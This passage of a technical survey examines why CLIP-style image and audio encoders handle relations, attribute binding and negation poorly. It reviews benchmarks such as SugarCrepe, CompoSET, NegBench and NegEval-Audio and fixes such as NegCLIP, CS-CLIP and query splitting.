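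Most of these captions had five sentences, far longer than a typical search query. When Garg and Shani kept only the sentence with the altered relation, accuracy rose to 55 per cent, while word counts gave 100 per cent. Short queries therefore lose much less information, though still a good deal. The roles of the objects are harder to recover. A probe distinguished "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" only 57 per cent of the time, and part of that accuracy may come from one arrangement being more plausible.

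Widening the vector from 512 to 768 numbers made no clear difference. Garg and Shani compared a 512-wide CLIP text encoder with two 768-wide ones that had the same number of layers. On the five-sentence captions, the probe scored 6.6 points above chance for the narrow encoder and 5.3 and 4.5 points for the wider ones, but these differences are within the margin of error.

In an older study that seems at first to disagree, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their vectors. It recovered captions such as "a cat to the left of a dog" word for word 6.2 per cent of the time from vectors of 512 numbers and 17.8 per cent from vectors of 768. But for captions without a relation, such as "a cat and a dog", the rate rose from 13.4 to 48.4 per cent, so the larger model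 was probably better at keeping the nouns rather than the relation. With an encoder trained specifically for reconstruction, the language model recovered 92.9 per cent of the test captions from a single vector. This shows that a single vector can hold such a caption, but that vector had 1,024 numbers, so the result does not prove that 512 would be enough.

The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different parts of the same comparison. Garg and Shani examined what remains of a relation in the text vector and did not probe the image encoder. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou examined the image vector and its match with the text. In their short captions, swapping "left" and "right" changed the text vector only slightly, but in nearly the same direction whatever objects the caption named. The text encoder kept some of the distinction, but in a direction that carries little information about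 the photographs.

Preserving the relation better in the text vector would therefore not be enough on its own, because the stronger signal could still point in the wrong direction. Earlier layers of the text encoder don't offer a better direction either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested 147 layers in the eight models for which the method proved reliable, and none matched the images well. Their spatial vectors avoid the problem because the parser takes the word "left" from the query, and the text encoder only has to represent the dog and the sofa.

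## Training on altered captions: what it repairs and what the tests hide

Random batches rarely contain a caption with the right objects in the wrong arrangement, so the obvious repair is to write such captions and add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO to make NegCLIP. NegCLIP scored far higher than CLIP on their benchmark, but later tests showed that much of the improvement depended little on the images.

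### The standard repair

For every caption in a batch, NegCLIP's training adds a copy with some of the words exchanged, so that "a black cat and a white dog" might become "a white cat and a black dog". The copies serve as hard negatives, which are wrong candidates that differ from the right one only in a detail. With ỹ for the vector of an altered caption, the image-to-text half of the loss becomes

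$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot\tilde y_j/\tau)}$$

The model now has to pick each image's caption from 2N candidates instead of N. The text-to-image half keeps its old form, because the batch contains no pictures made to match the altered captions. To make that half harder as well, Yuksekgonul and colleagues put similar photographs in the same batch.

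In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) measured an average accuracy on ARO of 48.5 per cent for CLIP and 82.4 per cent for NegCLIP.

However, an altered caption only ever appears as a wrong answer, so the text encoder can lower the loss without learning anything about pictures. It can move all odd sentences, such as "The grass is eating the horse", away from the region where the image vectors lie, which lowers their scores with every image. The model can then do well on a test with equally odd wrong captions by recognising odd sentences.

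### Captions that give themselves away

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the existing tests had this weakness. It used two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, and had each pick the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, including ARO, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Many wrong captions were implausible, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate", and others were badly ungrammatical.

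Their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 examples, each with an image, a right caption and a wrong one. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions under instructions to keep them sensible and fluent, and the researchers removed any that fit the image. They then scored the captions for plausibility and grammar with the two text-only models, and discarded examples until the right caption won by any given margin as often as the wrong one did. The two models therefore score about 50 per cent on the benchmark. The method cannot rule out clues that neither model measures.

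To compare old and new captions fairly, Hsieh and colleagues also altered COCO captions with the older rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Swapped words, old rules | Swapped words, SugarCrepe | Replaced words, old rules | Replaced words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 68.8 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
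| Humans | 100 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 |

The second row is the right baseline for NegCLIP because it shows what further training on COCO achieves without altered captions. Over that baseline, training on altered captions added 25.5 points on swapped words under the old rules but only 4.5 on SugarCrepe. For replaced words, the gain fell from 8.7 points to 0.6.

Hsieh and colleagues show the loophole most clearly with another model, which they trained on wrong captions made by inserting "no" or "not". It scored 99.5 per cent on test captions of the same kind, compared with 61.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. A model can pass that test just by spotting the negation. On SugarCrepe captions that add a false object or attribute without negation, the same model scored 85.8 per cent, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

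### The same meaning in other words

A model that rejects altered captions may also reject harmless changes of wording. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by adding a second correct caption to 4,757 of the SugarCrepe examples. One picture has the correct captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", while the wrong caption puts them "far from the water". The first correct caption shares more words with the wrong caption than with the second correct one. A model passes only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one, which would happen a third of the time with random scores.

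In Kargi and colleagues' measurements, NegCLIP also beat CLIP when the test included paraphrases, by 62.7 per cent to 59.7, a smaller gain than on SugarCrepe, where it scored 82.5 to CLIP's 76.8. But two other models trained on altered captions, CE-CLIP and CLoVe, scored 85.9 and 84.1 on SugarCrepe and only 55.6 and 51.1 with paraphrases, below the original CLIP. Their training had probably taught them to prefer the familiar wording over any rewording. Fine-tuning can avoid this drop, as another fine-tuned version of CLIP, called CLIC, scored 81.8 on SugarCrepe and 70.3 with paraphrases.

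### Adding a false detail

Swapping or replacing words leaves a caption about as long as before. Kargi and colleagues instead start with a short correct description, such as "a dog", and add a plausible but false detail, as in "a dog on a skateboard" for a picture with no skateboard. They call the longer text a half-truth and count how often a model scores the short description higher.

The language model Qwen3-8B split captions into phrases for objects and relations, then changed one element of a phrase to make it false. After automatic checks, the researchers compared the candidates with the images by hand and kept 1,437 comparisons. On the COCO examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent, CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0 per cent of cases and NegCLIP in 53.8 per cent.

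This seems to conflict with SugarCrepe, where a small CLIP model rejected a false extra object in 77 per cent of cases and a false extra attribute in 69 per cent, but the two tests start from different text. SugarCrepe extends a full caption, while the half-truth test extends a phrase of a few words that may leave out most of the picture, so its false addition can also bring in something true. If the caption says that elephants stand near a log, the half-truth places them away from the log. The log is in the picture, so a model that mostly matches words to objects raises the score of text that mentions it. Consistent with this, CLIP did worse when the false addition was a relation (27.8 per cent) than when it was an object phrase (40.2 per cent).

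The study's title also overstates what its test can show about search. The test compares two texts for one image, whereas a text search compares many images for one query. If adding "on a skateboard" to the query raises the score of every dog picture by the same amount, the order of the results does not change. The phrase helps only if it raises the scores of pictures with a skateboard more than the others. Half-truths do cause errors when a system chooses a caption for an image or accepts any caption that scores above a fixed threshold.

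### Training on phrases

Kargi and colleagues' remedy, CS-CLIP, trains on the phrases as well as on whole captions. For each image, it samples a true phrase, such as "brown horse", and an altered one, such as "white horse". With u and ũ for their vectors, the image-to-phrase half of the new loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot u_j/\tau)+\exp(x_i\cdot\tilde u_i/\tau)}$$

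One half of the loss trains the model to score each image's own phrase above the altered one and above the phrases of the other images in the batch. The other half trains it to pick the right image for each phrase and uses no altered phrases. Training averages the whole loss over two phrases per image and adds it to NegCLIP's loss with a weight of 0.5. The loophole should be smaller here, because "white horse" is a normal phrase that may correctly describe another image. The finished model searches the same way CLIP does.

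The table compares four models of the same size, with all figures in per cent. Retrieval is R@1 averaged over COCO, Flickr8k and both search directions. Classification is the average over seven image collections.

| Measure | CLIP | Fine-tuned on COCO | NegCLIP | CS-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truths, all | 34.0 | 43.8 | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| False object phrase | 40.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| False relation | 27.8 | 25.1 | 45.5 | 79.2 |
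| Sixteen tests of detail, choosing the caption | 52.1 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.0 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Classification without further training | 63.6 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 59.9 |

CS-CLIP avoids NegCLIP's loss in ordinary retrieval but does no better than plain fine-tuning. Its ten-point gain over CLIP therefore comes from further training on COCO-style captions, and its better handling of false details does not raise R@1. It loses somewhat less in classification than NegCLIP does.

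Altering the phrases matters more than simply training on phrases. Without altered phrases in its training, CS-CLIP scored 47.7 per cent on half-truths. A variant that altered objects and relations in whole captions instead even reached 82.7 per cent on false relations, but it scored seven points lower than CS-CLIP on false object phrases. Both encoders also needed training. Training only the text encoder gave 50.6 per cent on false relations, and training only the image encoder gave 47.1.

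The same program produced the training phrases and the test phrases, so CS-CLIP might have learned only that program's style. Kargi and colleagues checked this with test phrases from a different language model, Mistral, and accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent, far above CLIP's 28.6. Training on Mistral's phrases did not improve accuracy on the Mistral test, which suggests that the quality of the phrases matters more than their style. On CC3M, a set of captioned images from the web, CS-CLIP scored 66.2 per cent and CLIP 36.1.

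A model could also do well by preferring short texts. A stricter test excludes this by counting a case as correct only if the description with a true addition scores highest, the short description second and the half-truth last. Random scores would produce this order one time in six. On COCO, CLIP produced it in 18.9 per cent of cases, NegCLIP in 32.2 and CS-CLIP in 58.2. FSC-CLIP, a competing model trained on CC3M, had beaten NegCLIP on the plain half-truth test with 61.3 per cent but scored only 24.2 on the stricter one, so some of its success probably came from preferring short texts.

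The evidence for a broader improvement is weaker. ARO alone accounts for 2.4 of the 5.7 points that CS-CLIP gained over CLIP on the sixteen tests, and several of the tests use images from COCO or the related Visual Genome collection. On Winoground, CS-CLIP scored 29.8 per cent at choosing captions, the same as CLIP. Seven of the tests also contain altered images and require the model to match every image and caption correctly in both directions. CS-CLIP averaged 27.8 per cent on these seven, plain fine-tuning 27.2 and NegCLIP 25.7. Training on altered captions has therefore improved these models' ability to choose between captions much more than their ability to tell similar pictures apart.

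### Pictures that differ in one detail

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) is a benchmark for telling similar pictures apart. It has 80 computer-generated scenes and about 22 edited versions of each, which make 1,776 image pairs. Each edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin or what a person is doing. Every image has a short, a medium and a long caption, and at each length the two captions of a pair differ only in the edited detail.

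The scoring follows Winoground, with a text test (choosing captions), an image test (choosing images) and a group test that requires passing both.

Random scores pass the group test one time in six. The four scores have 4! = 24 possible orders, and four of them put both correct pairs on top, since the two correct pairs can come in either order and so can the two wrong ones. The chance is higher than one in sixteen, the product of the chance levels of the two separate tests (a quarter each), because the tests are not independent. Both use the same four scores, so a model that passes one is more likely to pass the other.

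All 22 dual encoders scored below this level of 16.7 per cent, even after allowing for the uncertainty from having only 80 scenes. The table gives group scores in per cent for four of them. DreamLIP was trained on detailed machine-written captions and on shorter pieces of those captions.

| Edit | CLIP | NegCLIP | DreamLIP | Largest SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 4.4 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
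| One colour changed | 20.4 | 30.6 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Two colours swapped | 2.2 | 3.2 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| Action changed | 7.9 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Object replaced | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 29.7 |
| Material changed | 1.7 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Number changed | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Object removed | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One object moved | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The overall score hides large differences between types of caption change. Every encoder scored above chance when a single colour changed, and the largest SigLIP 2 model recognised many changed actions. But when two objects swapped colours, so that both captions contained the same colour words, 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8 per cent or less. The exception, DreamLIP, was trained on fuller captions, which fits Gurung and colleagues' finding that captions mentioning more attributes help models learn binding.

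Longer captions made the task slightly harder. The largest SigLIP 2 model's score fell from 14.6 per cent with short captions to 12.4 per cent with long ones, even though the long captions were still within the input limit of CLIP-style text encoders. The edited words are a smaller part of a long caption, so they presumably affect its vector less. DreamLIP did about equally well at all three lengths.

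Training on altered captions helps a little with altered images. NegCLIP scored 7.0 per cent, up from 4.4 per cent for the CLIP model of the same size that it started from, though part of the gain may come from ordinary fine-tuning. Delisle and Perona conclude that altered captions do not help, because NegCLIP scored lower than a CLIP model trained on LAION data (7.8 per cent), but that model divides images into smaller patches and had different training data.

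### Why earlier tests gave higher scores

On BiVLC, an earlier benchmark with the same scoring, the 22 encoders scored between 47 and 62 per cent. For its second image, an image generator drew a new scene from the altered caption. In BiVLC and similar benchmarks, about 97 per cent of the pixels differ between the two images, compared with 8 per cent in CompoSET. Delisle and Perona argue that models pass the older tests by using these large differences.

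However, differences unrelated to the captions, such as another wallpaper, would favour the wrong match as often as the right one. They can help consistently only if they vary with the caption, for example if a generator shows a person watering plants in a garden and a person reading in a living room. Winoground's images also differ in about 97 per cent of their pixels, yet the same encoders score only 5 to 15 per cent on it. Its paired captions use the same words in a different order, so the models have fewer words to match with the other differences between the images.

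ColorSwap, another earlier benchmark, allows a closer comparison because it also tests captions with exchanged colours, using separately made images. DreamLIP scored 61.0 per cent on ColorSwap and 18.6 per cent on CompoSET's colour swaps, while the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 39.7 and 3.5 per cent. These gaps support Delisle and Perona's argument, although the scenes in the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would keep CompoSET's captions and generate the second image from scratch.

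### How a model can score below chance

Delisle and Perona interpret the very low scores on swapped colours as a systematic preference for the wrong match. The scores do not require that. Let x₀ and x₁ be the vectors of the original and the edited image, and y₀ and y₁ those of their captions. Three numbers decide the result:

$$M=(y_0-y_1)\cdot(x_0-x_1),\quad C=(y_0-y_1)\cdot(x_0+x_1),\quad P=(y_0+y_1)\cdot(x_0-x_1)$$

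M measures how well the change in the caption matches the change in the image. C is a preference for one caption whichever image it is paired with, and P is a preference for one image whichever caption it is paired with. The model passes the text test if M is larger than the absolute value of C, and the image test if M is larger than the absolute value of P. With random scores, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest in absolute value, and M is positive half the time, so the chance of passing both tests is again one in six.

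A real model can fall far below that level just because M is small. Suppose that it gives these similarities:

| | Image with red tin | Image with blue tin |
|---|---|---|
| "a red tin" | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| "a blue tin" | 0.270 | 0.272 |

Each caption scores highest with its own image, so a search would put the right picture first for both queries. But "a red tin" is the higher-scoring caption for both images, so the model fails the text test and therefore the group test. M is positive, at 0.006, but C is nine times as large.

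As on Winoground, nearly identical images make this kind of failure more likely. The CLIP vectors of the two images in a CompoSET pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, so x₀ − x₁ is short, which reduces M and P but not C. All 22 encoders did worse on the text test than on the image test, as this explanation predicts.

What's Up provides direct evidence of such preferences. Its photographs also differ only in where an object is. When choosing between captions with opposite prepositions, CLIP picked the right one for 92.2 per cent of the photographs with an object on a table or chair, but for only 22.3 per cent of those with an object under one. It scored 90.7 per cent for "left of" and 11.2 per cent for "right of". Its average over all the prepositions was 51.2 per cent, close to chance, but its group score was 1.2.

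A group score near zero therefore does not show that a vector lacks the detail, or that the model gets it backwards. Counting how often M is positive would be more informative, because a model without relevant information would get a positive M half the time. The image test is the part of CompoSET most relevant to text search. The largest SigLIP 2 model passed it in 29.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and most of the other models scored at or below chance. These encoders would still be unreliable at finding the right one of two nearly identical pictures.

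### Do the synthetic images limit the conclusion?

All of CompoSET's images come from one generator, and one of the two researchers checked them all, discarding 22.4 per cent of the attempted edits. In a later check of 300 pairs, two contained an unintended change, so faulty edits cannot explain the low scores. Every encoder also scored below chance on the real photographs of What's Up, so the pattern is not confined to synthetic images. That supports the conclusion for spatial relations, but not necessarily for materials or actions.

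The crowded scenes are a more serious limitation. An automatic detector found an average of 21 objects per image, compared with five or six in Winoground, BiVLC and SugarCrepe. Half of the edits change less than 5 per cent of the pixels. The smallest CLIP models divide an image into 49 patches, so an edit of that size covers the area of fewer than three patches. A model may fail because the object is small, even if it could bind the right colour to the same object in a close-up. Some scenes were also hard whatever the edit, and 17 of the 80 were in the hardest quarter for at least half of the encoders.

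The details can still be recognised, though. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a multimodal language model, chose between the options directly and reached a group score of 42.5 per cent. It had also written the benchmark's captions, which may have given it an advantage. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 12.0 and 13.0 per cent, no better than the best dual encoders, so processing image and text together does not by itself guarantee a better score.

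## Queries that exclude something: negation in images and sound

A search for "a street without cars" can return streets full of cars, and a search for "rain without thunder" can return thunderstorms. If the query vector is roughly a sum of the concepts in the query, "cars" adds its own direction and "without" changes little. A street with cars then matches more of the query than an empty street does, because it matches both "street" and "cars".

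Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, describe this with a simple linear model. Take two pictures of a street that differ only in the cars. If a is the car component of the picture with cars and b is the car component of the query vector, then

$$s(\text{with cars})-s(\text{without cars})=a\,b$$

Since a is positive, the order depends on the sign of b. The street with cars ranks first if b is positive, and the cars have no effect on the ranking if b is zero. The empty street ranks first only if b is negative.

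Training rarely pushes b below zero. Captions seldom mention what is absent, and according to *Know "No" Better* (2025), the negations in LAION-400M, a public training set, often have nothing to do with the picture. Even when a caption does describe an absence, the matching picture doesn't make b negative. A picture that fits "a street without cars" has no car component, so its similarity to the caption is the same whatever b is. A mismatched picture in the batch could make b negative, but only if it showed a similar street with cars.

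### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, measured the problem with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples made from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For its retrieval task, they added a statement such as "There is no x in the image" to ordinary captions, where x is an object that often appears in similar pictures but is absent from this one. A language model then reworded the captions. On COCO, CLIP's R@5 fell from 54.8 with the original captions to 48.0 with the negated ones.

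The drop shows that naming an absent object distracts the model, but the task hardly tests exclusion. A model that ignored the added words would score as well as before, because the rest of the caption still describes the right picture. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* provides evidence that few of the competing pictures contain the excluded object. In that study, a multimodal language model judged the first picture CLIP returned for each query. For 47.2 per cent of queries, the picture showed what was wanted, and for 40.3 per cent it also lacked the excluded object. Only about one in seven otherwise suitable pictures therefore contained the excluded object. By the benchmark's own labels, CLIP was right only 24 per cent of the time, because the labels accept one picture per query even when several fit.

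A harder version uses 10,000 pairs of generated images, one with a given object and one without it. When its captions included a negation, R@5 fell by 23 points for NegCLIP and by 18 points for ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation.

In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four captions for an image. The correct caption names something present, denies something absent, or does both. CLIP scored 39 per cent on COCO, where guessing gives 25, but its accuracy varied widely with the type of caption. On VOC2007, another set of photographs, it was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption named a present object and 3 per cent when the correct caption only denied an absent one.

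A model could score 3 per cent by ignoring "not" rather than reversing its meaning. For a photograph of a dog, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". Such a model picks the wrong answer because it names something in the picture. Larger CLIP models and newer encoders such as SigLIP did no better overall.

### Training on negated captions

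To supply the missing examples, Alhamoud and colleagues added negations to the captions of CC12M, a set of about ten million images from the web. A language model suggested absent objects, an object detector checked the image, and the language model wrote three new captions per image. A second set gave each image one right caption and three wrong ones, for training on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for CLIP on COCO in per cent:

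| Further training | R@5, original captions | R@5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CC12M, original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CC12M, negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Retrieval with negated queries improved by 9.8 points, but two thirds of that gain came from training on CC12M without negated captions. Adding negated captions contributed the other 3.3 points and nearly closed the gap with ordinary queries. The model could have closed that gap just by learning to ignore the object that the query excludes. Multiple-choice training made the model better at choosing captions but reduced the gain in retrieval.

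The variety of the training examples also matters. ConCLIP's training captions all followed one template, and the model learned to place negated captions at nearly the same point regardless of what they excluded. From such a vector, one can tell that the query excludes something but not what it excludes. For some queries, ConCLIP returned completely unrelated pictures.

### A direction for negation

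*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* examines whether CLIP already represents negation in a way that a small adjustment could use. The researchers had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier at each layer of CLIP's text encoder to tell the originals from the negated versions. The classifier at the fourth layer was right at least 99 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier only has to detect a word such as "no", without identifying which object the word applies to.

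The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a negation direction w. For a query with a negation, the researchers replace the vector h at the end-of-text marker with

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

at every layer, with α = 0.13. The factor ‖h‖ gives the added part the same scale as h. Because w is the same for every query, adding it only to the final vector would favour the same images whether the query excluded cars or people. At earlier layers it can do more, since the remaining layers combine the shifted vector with the words of the query.

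They tested this with 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, on 25,000 COCO photographs. A multimodal language model judged whether the first result showed what the query asked for and left out what it excluded. Steering raised the share of queries that passed from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent, slightly above the 53.1 per cent for a CLIP model fine-tuned on Alhamoud and colleagues' data. The researchers chose α for its effect on this kind of score, which may inflate the result a little. In a second test with unusual pictures, such as books not made of paper, R@1 rose from 0.60 to 0.80, but the test had only ten queries, so the gain is two queries.

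### A region near one concept and away from another

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, start by splitting the query. For "a dog but not on grass", a language model writes one caption for the dog and one for the grass, both without negation. CLIP encodes them as the vectors e_a (wanted) and e_n (unwanted). Around each lies a cap, the set of all vectors whose similarity to it is at least t. The target region is the part of the wanted cap that lies outside the unwanted one, and the search uses the direction through its centre:

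$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

Here α = arccos t is the angular radius of the caps, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The paper's formula has a plus sign before the second term, but the geometrically correct sign is minus, as in the paper's pseudocode.

In effect, the formula turns the wanted vector away from the unwanted one by the angle α − θ/2. With t = 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 between the two captions, α is 25.8 degrees and θ is 36.9 degrees, so the turn is 7.4 degrees and

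$$d\approx1.16\,e_a-0.21\,e_n$$

If the caps do not overlap, θ/2 is larger than α, and the formula turns the query *towards* the unwanted concept. At t = 0.95, near the top of the recommended range, this happens when the similarity between the two captions is below about 0.8.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues motivate the region by trying to prove that no single vector can represent "not a cat". Such a vector would have to give every picture without a cat a score of at least β + δ, where the margin δ is positive, and every cat picture a score of at most β. They show that β + δ cannot be positive and call this a contradiction, but it is not one, because β can be negative. For example, a vector pointing opposite to the cat direction could give cat pictures a score of −0.3 and all others a score near zero. Their method also ends with a single vector, so it does not need this proof. Nor does it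 depend on the negation condition in Kang and colleagues' impossibility argument.

On COCO, the method raised CLIP's R@1 for negated captions from 25.0 to 29.9, close to its 29.8 for the original captions. With SigLIP 2, the score rose from 32.0 to 43.3, compared with 43.4 for the originals. CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 39.2 to 66.3 per cent overall, and from 6.6 to 71.8 per cent on questions where the correct caption only states that an object is absent. Multiple-choice accuracy improved far more than retrieval, where scores rose only to about the level a model would reach by ignoring the exclusion.

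### Sounds that are not there

In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) built a similar benchmark for recordings, NegEval-Audio, from the test clips of two captioned sound collections, AudioCaps and Clotho. A language model extracted the sounds named in each caption and proposed others that would be plausible in the same scene. For a dog barking in the rain, it might propose thunder, a passing car or human speech.

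A caption may leave out a sound that is in the recording, so the sounds proposed as absent had to be checked. Kuan and Lee asked an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whether each sound was in the clip and kept only those it classified as absent. A person who listened to 200 clips agreed with 445 of 460 such classifications (96.7 per cent). The model did not have to interpret negation, because Kuan and Lee asked it only whether a sound was present.

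For the retrieval task, they added one absent sound to each caption and had a language model make the result fluent, as in "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The recordings to be searched stayed the same. The table gives averages in per cent for eight models, five of them versions of LAION-CLAP:

| | AudioCaps, original | AudioCaps, negated | Clotho, original | Clotho, negated |
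|---|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 | 34.1 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| R@5 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 38.4 | 35.8 |
| R@10 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

Every model lost accuracy on AudioCaps. WAVE-7B, which builds its embeddings with a multimodal language model, lost less than most, with R@1 dropping from 44.0 to 39.6. On Clotho, one LAION-CLAP version improved slightly, from 15.3 to 16.1.

The multiple-choice questions follow the NegBench pattern, with four captions per recording. The ranges over the eight models, in per cent, were:

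| What the right answer does | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| Names present sounds | 67.4–85.4 | 41.1–75.0 |
| Denies an absent sound | 0.2–1.1 | 1.9–7.1 |
| Does both | 14.0–51.3 | 19.7–49.9 |

As with images, scores near zero suggest that the models choose the caption that mentions sounds in the recording, even if it says those sounds are absent.

### How far a negation moves the vector

Kuan and Lee made 1,000 pairs of recordings from ESC-50 clips to test negation without the noise of real captions. Both recordings in a pair contain the same two sounds. One also contains a third sound, Y, and the other has a different sound of similar type and loudness instead of Y.

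For each pair, they compared the query "P, with no Y", where P stands for the two shared sounds, with two altered versions. One was "P, with Y". The other kept the negation but replaced one of the shared sounds. The ratio of the two changes is

$$\frac{1-\cos(q_{\text{no }Y},\,q_{\text{with }Y})}{1-\cos(q_{\text{no }Y},\,q_{\text{other sound}})}$$

In LAION-CLAP, reversing the meaning of a query with "no" moved the text vector on average only 30 per cent as far as changing one sound. In WAVE-7B, the figure was 12 per cent. Some difference is natural, since negation affects a single small word and changing a sound replaces a whole phrase. But the query with "no" was also about as close to its opposite as to a paraphrase with the same meaning.

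The encoder also poorly represents which sound a query excludes. Versions of a query that listed the same sounds but excluded different ones had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 when one sound was replaced with another.

For the query "P, with Y", the recording that contained Y scored 0.072 higher on average than the one without it. For "P, with no Y", it still scored 0.018 higher on average. The negation reduced the gap by three quarters but did not reverse it.

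### Subtracting the excluded sound

Kuan and Lee then tried to correct the query without training. If e_C is the vector of the full caption and e_neg the vector of the excluded sound alone, the corrected query is

$$e^*=e_C-0.2\,e_{\text{neg}}$$

A space with only two directions, rain and thunder, shows what this does. The vector for rain is (1, 0) and the vector for thunder is (0, 1). A recording of both has the vector (0.71, 0.71), and so do the captions "rain with thunder" and "rain without thunder" if the encoder ignores "without". Subtracting 0.2 times the thunder vector from the second caption gives (0.71, 0.51). The cosine similarities are:

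| Caption | Recording of rain | Recording of rain and thunder |
|---|---|---|
| "rain with thunder" | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "rain without thunder", uncorrected | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "rain without thunder", 0.2 subtracted | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| "rain without thunder", 0.5 subtracted | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Choosing a caption for the rain recording means comparing the scores in its column. The two captions tie without a correction, but subtracting 0.2 puts the right one ahead, 0.81 to 0.71. A search instead compares the scores in a row. The corrected query still contains a lot of thunder, so the thunderstorm ranks first, 0.99 to 0.81. The rain recording ranks first only if more than 0.41 is subtracted.

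Real sound vectors are not at right angles to each other, which limits how much can be subtracted. If the vectors for thunder and rain have a similarity of 0.6, subtracting one unit of thunder also removes 0.6 units of rain. In one LAION-CLAP version, R@5 for negated AudioCaps queries rose from 60.3 to 61.8 with a subtraction weight of 0.2, but dropped to 55.4 with a weight of 0.5 and 36.8 with a weight of 1. Another model, M2D-CLAP-2025, did best at 0.5.

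With the weight fixed at 0.2, average R@5 rose by 1.2 points on AudioCaps, recovering about an eighth of the drop caused by negation. On Clotho, where the drop was much smaller, it rose by 1.7 points, recovering two thirds. Most of the improvement in choosing captions came from WAVE-7B, whose accuracy rose from 43.5 to 54.5 per cent on AudioCaps and from 42.2 to 52.4 per cent on Clotho. The changes for the other seven models ranged from −0.7 to 3.5 points.

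Kuan and Lee's retrieval results do not establish their conclusion that negation fails because of a deep problem in the geometry of the embedding space, one that requires new training. Each negated query is an ordinary caption with an exclusion added, so deleting the exclusion should bring R@5 on AudioCaps back to about 69.5, far above any score from subtraction.

### Splitting the query

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, tested such a deletion on images. A small text model finds the excluded part of the query and removes it, so that "a kitchen with no toaster" becomes "a kitchen". CLIP ranks the collection by what remains. A separate score for "a photo of a toaster" then adjusts the order of the first 50 results:

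$$A'=A+0.3\,(c-e)\,g$$

A is the similarity to the wanted part, and e is the similarity to the excluded object. The reference value c marks the point at which the object is as likely to be present as absent, estimated from 300,000 other images. The factor g, between 0 and 1, weakens the adjustment for images that match the wanted part poorly. To get a steadier ranking, the system also averages an image's ranks for two wordings of the query, with and without "a photo of". The table gives R@1 for the negated captions in per cent, with MSR-VTT as the video collection:

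| Query | COCO | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Full caption, two wordings | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| Exclusion deleted | 29.4 | 27.0 |
| Exclusion deleted, two wordings | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| The same, with a penalty for the excluded object | 33.3 | 30.6 |

Deletion alone comes within half a point of SpaceVLM's 29.9 on COCO. The penalty, the only step that excludes anything, adds 1.5 points on COCO and almost nothing on MSR-VTT, probably because few competing items contain the excluded object.

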